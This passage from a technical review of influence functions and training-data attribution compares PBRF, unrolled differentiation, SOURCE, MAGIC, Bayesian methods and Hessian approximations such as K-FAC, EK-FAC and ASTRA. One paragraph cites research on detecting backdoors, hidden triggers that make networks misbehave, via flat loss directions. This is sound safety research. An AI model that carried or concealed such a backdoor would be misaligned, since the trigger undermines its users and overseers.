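Their second assumption causes problems in practice. In their ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the usual regularization was about 0.0001, far too weak to make the Hessian positive definite. The conjugate gradient method, which requires a positive definite matrix, gave scores with no predictive power, so they switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not require one. The fourth assumption concerns TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from checkpoints saved during training.

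For the fifth, they derived a bound on how far two training runs can separate if they start from the same parameters and one gives some examples an extra weight $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$, the distance is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\,\bigl(1+e^{2AS}\bigr),\qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

$C$ bounds how much the extra weight changes the gradient. $A$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, so it is at least as large as the absolute value of any Hessian eigenvalue. A larger top eigenvalue therefore weakens this guarantee, though it does not weaken the earlier error bounds for convex models.

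But the bound ignores the sign of the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by $|1-\eta\lambda|$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the runs move apart if $\lambda$ is negative. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=-5$, the distance grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. On a convex loss with small enough steps, the distance grows at most in proportion to $S$. So non-convexity can harm the comparison with retraining more than it harms the formula itself.

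Schioppa and colleagues observed exponential separation in practice. They continued training a checkpoint of BERT, a language model, on movie reviews, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, giving 16 training examples extra weight. They kept the order of the batches fixed so that random variation could not explain the separation. The distance between the runs grew quickly at first, then at a slower exponential rate.

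They then tested how the accuracy of the predictions changed with further training. Starting from one checkpoint, they continued training with the weight of each of 32 training examples slightly reduced in turn, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the correlation between influence scores and the changes in loss was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They concluded that influence functions can predict the result of a short period of further training but not of full retraining. This is consistent with the low warm-start correlations that Bae and colleagues found after retraining for half as long as the original training.

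Wei and colleagues tested the same idea more carefully. They trained the model further with and without an example, and averaged the difference over random seeds. Simple products of gradients predicted this difference well at first, but became less accurate as training continued. The accuracy of influence functions was steadier, but never matched the simpler methods at their best. These results go against the view that influence functions are highly accurate once the comparison accounts for extra training.

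Schioppa and colleagues criticize Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity. This criticism applies to the textbook formula but only weakly to the PBRF, which needs some damping and a loss that is convex in the network's output. A stronger objection is that a PBRF solution may not resemble any training run that someone would carry out.

### Edge edits and groups of examples

Researchers have since widely adopted the PBRF. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used it as the target for influence estimates on language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a classical approach.

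*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the items in a network from their features and connections. The paper estimates the effect of adding or deleting one connection, or edge. Its version of the PBRF keeps the two penalties but raises the loss on the original graph while lowering it on the edited one. The estimate also includes a term for the edit's immediate effect on predictions, since changing an edge changes how information flows even if the parameters stay the same.

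The newer method's estimates reached correlations of up to 0.95 with the measured effects, while an older method's reached 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures. But the study checked the newer estimates against its own proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and the older ones against ordinary retraining. A fair comparison would check both methods against both references.

A test with newly trained models is more informative. Heo and colleagues made the edge edits that their method predicted would lower the validation loss, then trained new models on the edited graphs. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, a network of scientific papers, and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed, a similar network. Deleting random edges gave 81.1% on Cora and 75.7% on PubMed. The estimates were therefore somewhat useful for retraining, but the gains were small, and on PubMed the gain was smaller than the variation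 between runs.

Choi and colleagues used the PBRF to study the removal of groups. The standard formula already ranked groups well, but its errors in estimating the size of a group's effect grew when the group's members had very different effects. When they added the curvature of the removed examples, which the formula leaves out, the estimates explained more of the variation in the PBRF results ($R^2$). Splitting each group into two clusters, with a separate weight for each, raised $R^2$ further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet with 1% removed. These figures measure only how well the estimates approximate the PBRF, so the corrected estimates might not predict retraining any better.

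### When the PBRF is enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate, but for a different question from the one people usually ask. High agreement with the PBRF supports the claim of accuracy, but this agreement is partly built in, because the damped Gauss-Newton formula is by construction the first-order approximation of the PBRF. Comparing the two tests only the linearization and the solver. The PBRF is therefore a good reference for choosing a solver, as Klochkov and Liu did, but agreement with it doesn't show how well influence estimates predict the effect of retraining.

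The PBRF is also useful for debugging an existing model. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the examples by self-influence under the PBRF. Inspecting the top 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. The ranking only has to put suspicious examples near the top, so it doesn't have to predict the result of retraining.

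Influence estimates are also suitable for guiding short fine-tuning. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On movie reviews this worked much better than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was only about 2% higher.

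Finding out how a model would behave if it had never seen an example requires retraining. The two-parameter network above fits both examples exactly, so the gradient of the second example's loss is zero. The influence formula and the PBRF therefore both predict that removing that example changes nothing, but retraining from scratch without it changes the prediction for it from 1 to 0. A large network that has memorized an example may behave the same way, which matters when deciding what data to leave out of the next model or estimating how much a data source contributed.

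The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* argues that, apart from finding mislabelled examples, there was almost no outside evidence that influence functions reveal how data affects a network's behavior. It concludes that they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for predicting the results of changing a dataset. A later edit adds one successful prediction, that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A commenter points out that learning an example and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it.

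Two measures of influence can disagree even when the loss is convex. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a logistic regression with a strongly convex loss on FashionMNIST so that they could compute each kind of influence accurately. Ranking the training examples by the inverse-Hessian formula and by the effect of a single gradient step gave almost uncorrelated results. Both rankings were valid, because they measured different kinds of influence. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an estimator only with a reference that measures the same kind.

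That advice prevents unfair tests, but it gives users no basis for choosing a reference. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that researchers still don't all agree on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks. The PBRF doesn't rule out a useful link with retraining, such as the moderate correlation in the leave-one-out test on GPT-2.

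## Influence functions derived without convexity

The PBRF justifies the influence formula by changing what the formula is taken to estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead start from an ordinary training run and ask how the final parameters would change if one example had slightly less weight throughout. They prove that, under certain conditions, this change approaches the one given by the influence formula as training continues, even if the loss is not convex.

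### Following one example through training

If example $z$ loses a small weight $\varepsilon$, a step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\bigl[\nabla R(\theta_t)-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\bigr].$$

Let the response $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Removing $z$ takes away a weight of $1/n$, so the predicted change in the parameters is $r_t/n$. Differentiating the step gives

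$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at $\theta_t$. The response starts at zero because the initial parameters don't depend on the data. When training uses small batches, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch, and the gradient term appears only in steps whose batch contains $z$, scaled up to compensate.

Unrolled differentiation needs neither convergence nor an inverse Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues run it alongside training, storing one extra vector the size of the model for each removed example or group, however long training lasts.

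The recursion is the same as that of the iterative solver for $H^{-1}g$, except that the Hessian and the gradient change during training. Suppose they stay fixed, the step size is 0.01 and the gradient has a component of 1 in every direction. The response then develops like this:

| Curvature | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
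| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.02 | 11 | 24 billion | None |

In directions of positive curvature, the response approaches $1/\lambda$, the multiplier in the influence formula. It grows steadily in flat directions and exponentially in directions of negative curvature.

The response therefore diverges if training converges to a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, so training stays put, but the slightest change in an example's weight sends the parameters downhill to a point far away. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that this may be a limitation of using a derivative to define influence at all.

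### The theorem and its conditions

If training converges to a local minimum $\theta^*$, which may be flat in some directions, the theorem states that the response approaches the form

$$H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+r_{\text{null}}.$$

Here $H^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian at $\theta^*$, so the first term is the influence formula with the flat directions left out. The second term is a vector in the null space that depends on the path training took and may never converge. For logistic regression and other generalized linear models, it is zero throughout training.

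The formula doesn't require a unique minimum. Different runs can end at different minima, each with its own Hessian and response. The formula predicts how each trained model shifts, and so how the whole distribution of trained models shifts.

The theorem has six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change gradually with the parameters |
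| Step sizes | They shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite |
| Boundedness | The parameters and the response stay finite |
| No flat component | At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the null space |
| Gap above zero | Across all local minima, every nonzero eigenvalue exceeds one fixed positive number |
| Fast convergence | Near the minima, the parameters approach their endpoint quickly enough that their distance from it, added up over time, is finite |

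In the fourth row of the first table, the "no flat component" condition fails and the response keeps growing. Training examples usually satisfy this condition. If a direction has no Gauss-Newton curvature, moving along it doesn't change any training prediction to first order, so no training example's gradient has a component along it. A training example can violate the condition only if the residual cancels the Gauss-Newton curvature in some direction.

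The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, $\lambda$, determines how long convergence takes. Once the parameters have settled, the remaining error in the curved directions shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the step sizes so far.

The theorem requires the largest eigenvalue to be finite but does not otherwise restrict its size, so two networks with largest eigenvalues of 10 and 10,000 can both satisfy it. Since the step sizes shrink toward zero, they eventually become small enough for either network. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that influence estimates get worse as the largest eigenvalue grows.

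But the theorem only compares two derivatives, and both can fail to predict the effect of removing an example entirely. Both fail for the earlier two-parameter model that fits both of its training examples exactly.

### The test on concrete data

The comparison of unrolled differentiation and influence functions on the concrete-strength data (UCI Concrete), mentioned earlier, was a test of this theorem. Their predictions agreed closely, with a correlation that rose to about 90% during training and was higher for smaller step sizes, as the theory suggests.

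Mlodozeniec and colleagues also measured how much of the output's gradient lay in the null space of the Hessian. The share stayed tiny, so the unpredictable term $r_{\text{null}}$ hardly affected the predictions. This is good evidence that influence functions can substitute for unrolling on this problem, but the networks they describe for this dataset have only about 5,000 and 34,000 parameters.

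They set the cut-off for the pseudo-inverse at 0.0001 times the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, every direction with curvature below 0.01 counts as flat. If it is 1,000, the cut-off rises to 0.1. The largest eigenvalue can therefore affect the computed scores, even though the theorem puts no limit on it.

They also include the curvature of the weight penalty in the Hessian. Training minimizes the loss plus the penalty, so the Hessian of the loss alone can have negative eigenvalues even after training converges.

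Influence functions lose some information compared with unrolling. In another test on Concrete and MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data and trained 50 networks on each reduced dataset. Only unrolled differentiation predicted how the removal changed the variance of the outputs between runs.

### Doubtful conditions in large networks

The gap above zero is the hardest condition to believe for a large network. Nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero, and if approximate symmetries cause many of these, as Kühn and Rosenow argue, those are small but not exactly zero. With a step size of 0.1, training needs a million steps to get 63% of the way to its limit along a direction with curvature 0.00001. Even if the theorem applies to such a network, the training run may be far too short for the theorem to matter.

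Convergence to a local minimum is also doubtful. The ResNet-18 that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on ImageNet had almost as much negative curvature as positive, and negative curvature makes the response grow. ReLU units break the smoothness condition, but the Concrete networks used a smooth alternative instead. In practice, training also stops after a finite number of steps, often with a step size large enough to keep the largest Hessian eigenvalue near its stability limit.

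The null-space share may also be larger for some inputs than it was on Concrete. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) study backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. They argue that a backdoor must rely on directions in which the loss on normal data is flat, because it would otherwise disturb normal behavior, and they confirm this in a toy model. Their Hessian is computed only on trusted examples, so these directions need not be flat for training data that includes the trigger.

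### Models drawn from a Boltzmann distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' other theorem treats the trained model as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, without reference to a path through training. In this distribution, parameters $\theta$ have a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta R(\theta)}$, so a larger $\beta$ concentrates the distribution more on the lowest points of the loss. Gradient descent with suitable added noise produces such a distribution in the long run, which makes the distribution a plausible model of ordinary training with random batches.

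Reducing an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the distribution of models. Suppose we approximate this change by shifting every model from $\theta$ to $\theta+\varepsilon r(\theta)$, and choose $r$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and reweighted distributions. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. By the theorem, for large $\beta$ and small $\varepsilon$, the best $r$ at the global minima is given by the pseudo-inverse influence formula.

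This theorem also requires the nonzero eigenvalues to be bounded away from zero and the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum. The earlier two-valley loss $(\theta^2-1)^2$ shows why the second condition is needed. The tilt makes the left valley lower, so for large $\beta$ nearly all models end up there, but the influence formula still puts half of them in the right valley. The second condition excludes this case, but in a real network an example's loss may well be lower at some minima than at others.

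### Bayesian influence functions

A distribution over models also makes it possible to estimate influence without a Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses a distribution centered on the trained parameters, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_iL(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Giving example $z$ extra weight changes the average test loss under this distribution at a rate of

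$$-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(z,\theta),L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\bigr).$$

If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together among nearby models, extra weight on one lowers the loss on the other.

The covariance takes the place of the inverse Hessian. If the distribution is roughly Gaussian, its variance along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is $1/(\lambda+\gamma)$, so the models spread out most in flat directions. The covariance then equals the damped influence formula to leading order, with $\lambda$ measured on the summed loss and $\gamma$ as the damping. It also includes higher-order effects. It stays finite even when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, because the loss cannot fall below zero and the penalty keeps the models close to $\hat\theta$.

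To sample nearby models, the method takes gradient steps with added noise and records the loss on every training and test example along the way. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9 of about 2 million parameters, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) matched that of influence functions using EK-FAC, a low-compute, layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix. It scored slightly higher with fewer training examples to attribute and slightly lower with more, though the second difference was within the margin of error.

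The results were worse for Pythia-14M, a small language model. Even after a wide search for good settings, the LDS was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain dot products of gradients. The paper attributes the gap to poor sampling, and nobody yet knows how to choose $\gamma$ and the scale of the loss in advance. These settings can also imply very heavy damping. On CIFAR-10 they correspond to a damping of 50 on the Hessian of the average loss, so in the Gaussian approximation curvature would matter only in the few directions where it is largest.

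The method's running time depends on the size of the model and the number of examples. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the ResNet-9. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for 400 training sequences and 18 queries, because EK-FAC has a large fixed overhead. That overhead would matter less with many more queries. The study did no retraining at this scale, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is on large models.

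### Approximate unrolling with SOURCE

Storing every step of a long training run takes too much memory for a large model. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each.

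For a segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\lambda$ gets the multiplier

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\lambda}}{\lambda},$$

which behaves much like damping of $1/(\eta K)$, as stopping the iterative solver early does. A single segment therefore gives roughly the ordinary influence formula, with the damping set by the length of training instead of by hand.

Each later segment multiplies the effect along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $e^{-\eta K\lambda}$. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this erases almost all of the effect where the curvature is 1 but keeps about 90% of it where the curvature is 0.01. The lasting effects of early training data are therefore mostly in the flatter directions. A negative $\lambda$ would make the exponential grow, so SOURCE uses EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues.

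The experiments used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10, on models of up to 120 million parameters. It also did best when networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, where influence functions did worse than TracIn's simpler sums of gradient products. When training had two stages with different data, SOURCE could attribute the final predictions to the first stage, which the influence formula cannot separate from the second. But all the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

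### Exact unrolling with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid SOURCE's approximations by working backward from the end of training. For plain gradient descent, let $u_T$ be the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. Each backward step computes

$$u_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,u_{t+1},$$

and the effect of $z$ through step $t$ is $\eta_t\,u_{t+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. Adding these up over all steps gives the exact derivative for every training example in a single pass. An algorithm called REPLAY keeps only a few of the intermediate states in memory and recomputes the others when it needs them.

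Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the prediction target. They fixed the initialization and batch order, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model, and predicted how removing data would change that model. With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while the best existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 on a fine-tuning task and the other methods did no better than chance.

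Part of this gap arises because the other methods aim to predict the average over many runs, so variation specific to one run is noise for them. Even so, MAGIC uses the same kind of first-order approximation as an influence function, and its networks are not convex, so the approximation was not what made the other methods inaccurate for small removals. MAGIC's LDS fell when it was used to predict the effect of removing 20% of the data, as one would expect from linearization error.

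MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model for each test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. But attributing 100 test examples would still take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs.

The method also requires a smooth training process, in which a small change in the weights of the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialization. The scores then leave out the data from those steps.

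Long training runs remain a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the backward gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

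The scores were accurate over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows from training a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the median LDS fell to about zero with 400-step windows and small batches, but window length and batch size changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

The rankings of individual blocks of text also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Broader patterns did recur, such as worked examples and simple arithmetic facts having unusually large effects, both helpful and harmful.

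## Whether a more accurate Hessian improves attribution

Misestimating an eigenvalue can distort self-influence scores even when the eigenvalue's size does not. A direction with an eigenvalue of 100 typically contributes about as much to a self-influence score as one with an eigenvalue of 1, because its gradient components are larger. But if we estimate the eigenvalue as 10 instead of 100, the direction's contribution becomes ten times too large and outweighs the others. The dispute over the largest eigenvalue is about its size, but anyone who works with a large network also has to decide how accurately to estimate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, because the exact Hessian is impractical to compute.

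Better estimates of the Hessian improve attribution in small networks. The evidence from language models is more limited, and a popular correction to the eigenvalues makes little difference there.

### From the Hessian to K-FAC

The usual approximations form a chain, in which each matrix is cheaper and cruder than the one before:

| Matrix | What it leaves out | Eigenvalues | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
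| Hessian | Nothing | Some may be negative | Exact |
| Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ | The residual $R$ | None negative | Changed |
| Block-diagonal $G$ | Curvature between layers | Closer together, with the same sum | Each lies within one layer |
| EK-FAC | Some of the structure within a layer | Correct curvature along its own directions | Restricted to a simple product form |
| K-FAC | The link between a layer's inputs and its gradients | Products of two averages | The same as in EK-FAC |

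The two-parameter network with output $ab$ shows the first two steps. At $a=b=1.1$, its Hessian has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21. Dropping $R$ changes them to 2.42 and 0. If each parameter is its own layer, then also dropping the curvature between layers makes both eigenvalues 1.21. This halves the largest eigenvalue, which doubles the influence estimate, and removes the flat direction.

K-FAC and EK-FAC simplify the block of each layer. Let $h$ be the inputs to a layer and $s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The layer's block of $G$ is then the average of $hh^\top\otimes ss^\top$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the average of the product with the product of the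 averages:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[hh^\top\otimes ss^\top\bigr]\approx\mathbb E\bigl[hh^\top\bigr]\otimes\mathbb E\bigl[ss^\top\bigr].$$

This saves a lot of memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while the two averages have a million entries each.

Each eigenvector of the K-FAC matrix combines an eigenvector $p$ of the first average with an eigenvector $q$ of the second. EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps these eigenvectors and recalculates the eigenvalues:

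$$\lambda_{\text{K-FAC}}=\mathbb E\bigl[(p^\top h)^2\bigr]\,\mathbb E\bigl[(q^\top s)^2\bigr],\qquad \lambda_{\text{EK-FAC}}=\mathbb E\bigl[(p^\top h)^2(q^\top s)^2\bigr].$$

Suppose there are two training examples and, along one direction, the squared input and squared gradient are both 4 on the first example and both 0 on the second. The curvature along this direction is 8. EK-FAC gives this value, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gives $2\times2=4$. If the large input and the large gradient instead occur on different examples, the curvature is 0. EK-FAC gives 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

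EK-FAC's eigenvalues are the best possible for its eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors may be wrong. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues, and conclude that for large models EK-FAC has much smaller error than the iterative solver LiSSA. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are correct, so the bound omits eigenvector error, which is the only error EK-FAC cannot correct.

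### All five matrices on small networks

*Better Hessians Matter* compared the five matrices on its digit classifiers, which are small enough that it could compute the exact Hessian. The networks used tanh units because in a ReLU network $R$ is zero within each layer, so the Hessian and $G$ have identical diagonal blocks.

The exact Hessian generally had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS), closely followed by $G$, then block-diagonal $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences shrank as training went on and were small after 1,000 epochs. They grew with depth. However, LDS fell with depth for every matrix, including the exact Hessian, so errors in the estimated curvature cannot fully explain the decline.

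The study also measured the error of each approximation by multiplying training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checking how far the results were from the original gradients. The next table divides the total change from the Hessian to K-FAC among the four steps. The first number in each cell is the step's percentage of the added error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

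| Setting | Hessian to $G$ | $G$ to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 4, 72 | 7, 13 | 30, −2 | 60, 18 |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 3, 19 | 13, 26 | 27, 30 | 58, 24 |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0, 5 | 8, 47 | 51, 9 | 41, 39 |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 0, 12 | 7, 9 | 29, 34 | 65, 46 |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0, 40 | 9, 25 | 39, 12 | 52, 24 |
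| 1 layer, 32 units | 1, 12 | 20, 47 | 9, 10 | 70, 31 |
| 1 layer, 64 units | 4, 19 | 22, 25 | 39, 21 | 35, 35 |
| 1 layer, 128 units | 9, 14 | 20, 43 | 26, 10 | 45, 32 |

The first five networks had 16 units per layer, and the last three trained for 100 epochs. The study's text describes some of the LDS figures as percentage points, but each row adds up to 100, so the figures must be shares of the total drop.

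K-FAC's cruder eigenvalues were the largest source of error in six of the eight settings. In the tests of depth and training time, they accounted for 41% to 65% of the error. According to the study's abstract, they also caused most of the loss in attribution quality, but in the table their share of the lost LDS was never more than 46%. They were the largest cause of that loss in only two settings. In the other six, the largest cause was the removal of curvature between layers (three settings), the removal of $R$ (two) or the change of eigenvectors (one).

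The error and LDS results differ most after 10 epochs, when dropping $R$ added 4% of the error but caused 72% of the lost LDS. The way error is measured may partly explain this. If an approximation has the right eigenvectors but gives one of them the eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, the squared error in that direction is proportional to $(\lambda/\hat\lambda-1)^2$. This factor is 81 when the estimate is ten times too small, but only 0.81 when it is ten times too large. The measure also gives more weight to directions with large gradient components, which usually have large eigenvalues. Dropping $R$ mainly changes the eigenvalues near zero, so it can distort an influence score while adding little to the measured error.

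It is surprising that $R$ helped so much after only 10 epochs of training, when the network is far from a minimum and its Hessian may have many negative eigenvalues. The influence formula lacks its usual justification when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, and Bae and colleagues' argument for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) supports using $G$ for such a network. But the PBRF is a different target from retraining, and $R$ also changes the positive eigenvalues. To find out which part of $R$ helped, one could remove only the negative eigenvalues from the exact Hessian and measure the LDS again.

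Further measurements fit some of the pattern. $R$ made up less of the Hessian as training went on. In deeper networks, $R$ made up more of the Hessian, and curvature between layers made up much more of $G$. K-FAC and EK-FAC matched the eigenvectors of the block-diagonal matrix less well as depth increased, and correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix that mismatch. But these trends do not explain why dropping $R$ caused 40% of the lost LDS with four layers and only 19% with eight.

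Some of the shares may be noise, because the study's confidence intervals were fairly wide for short training and deep networks. After 1,000 epochs, the five matrices gave similar results, so even a large share of the lost LDS is a small amount.

The study's untested cut-off of 0.0001 is a bigger concern. Each approximation changes the eigenvalues, so it can move some of them across the cut-off and thereby include or exclude whole directions. Some of the differences between the matrices may therefore come from the cut-off.

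### ASTRA's corrections to EK-FAC

Wang and colleagues tested the value of a more accurate inverse on larger networks, with the same damping for the methods they compared. Their solver, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it by repeating

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha(P+\delta I)^{-1}\bigl[(G+\delta I)x-g\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $g$ is the gradient for the test example. The expression in square brackets is zero when $x$ is the exact solution. ASTRA estimates it from a small batch of training data without the simplifications of EK-FAC, and uses EK-FAC only to decide how far to move in each direction.

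Preconditioning with EK-FAC, as ASTRA does, helps most in flat directions. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, with no damping. The ordinary iterative solver needs about 7,000 steps to halve the error in the flat direction. If EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors but estimates the eigenvalues as 80 and 0.02, then with $\alpha=0.5$ each step of ASTRA multiplies the remaining error by 0.375 in the steep direction and by 0.75 in the flat one. Three steps are then enough to at least halve the error in both directions.

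Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on tasks ranging from predicting the strength of concrete to fine-tuning GPT-2, and retrained between 1,000 and 10,000 models for each task. ASTRA raised the LDS of influence functions in almost every case, to around 0.5 on many tasks. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a learning rate of 0.01 worked on all four tasks where they compared it with the ordinary solver. The ordinary solver's best learning rate varied from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS was very sensitive to the learning rate.

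The largest gain was for a ResNet-9, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over several trained models, ASTRA's scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, and EK-FAC handles this by assuming that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics. ASTRA corrects the errors these assumptions cause.

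These results are stronger evidence that accurate curvature helps than the comparison of five matrices, because the networks are larger and the damping is realistic. However, they concern only the approximations made in going from $G$ to EK-FAC. ASTRA converges to the inverse of the damped $G$, so it does not recover anything lost by dropping $R$.

A more accurate inverse Hessian cannot remove other sources of error. On FashionMNIST, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after Wang and colleagues averaged scores across models trained with different random seeds. They suggest that randomness in training was the main limit on accuracy there. They also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, the method that divides training into segments. More accurate curvature helped in calculating an example's effect within a segment, but they found no evidence that it helped in calculating how much of that effect remained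 after later segments.

A poor estimate of the test loss can also limit attribution accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' work on flat validation minima, a second-order formula for the validation loss helped greatly without any improvement to the Hessian.

ASTRA also needs more computation for each query. Once EK-FAC has its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, it can invert the matrix for a new test example directly, while ASTRA needs another 200 to 300 steps. These steps add little to the total if the user also has to calculate the gradient of every training example, but proportionally more if those gradients are already stored.

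### Eigenvalue correction in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models they trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose properties that a model might learn from particular sentences, such as the grammar of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. For each property, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained it. At the largest size, removing the sentences with words like "anymore" lowered accuracy on the test of their grammar from 86% to 54%, so the full model had learned much of this grammar from those sentences.

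They then checked whether they could use influence scores to find the removed sentences. For each grammatical test sentence, they compared its scores with those of an ungrammatical version, ranked the training sentences by the difference, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. They used only test sentences that the full model got right and the other model got wrong.

The main comparison was between three methods that treat curvature differently. GradSim ignores it and compares gradients directly. TrackStar uses averages of products of compressed gradients, calculated with the real labels. K-FAC is the closest of the three to the Gauss-Newton matrix. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts about the world, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Accounting for curvature therefore helped, but the method that should be most accurate did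 not always perform best.

Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues hardly mattered. The next table gives the average percentage of top-ten sentences with the property, over the four grammatical properties:

| Method | Damping 0.01 | Damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| K-FAC | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC with a faster compression method | 52.7 | 54.1 |

EK-FAC gained at most 0.4 points over K-FAC with the same compression, and the two methods' rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97. Sindlinger and colleagues decided the correction was not worth another pass through the data. Their choice of gradient compression made a larger difference, about 2 to 3 points.

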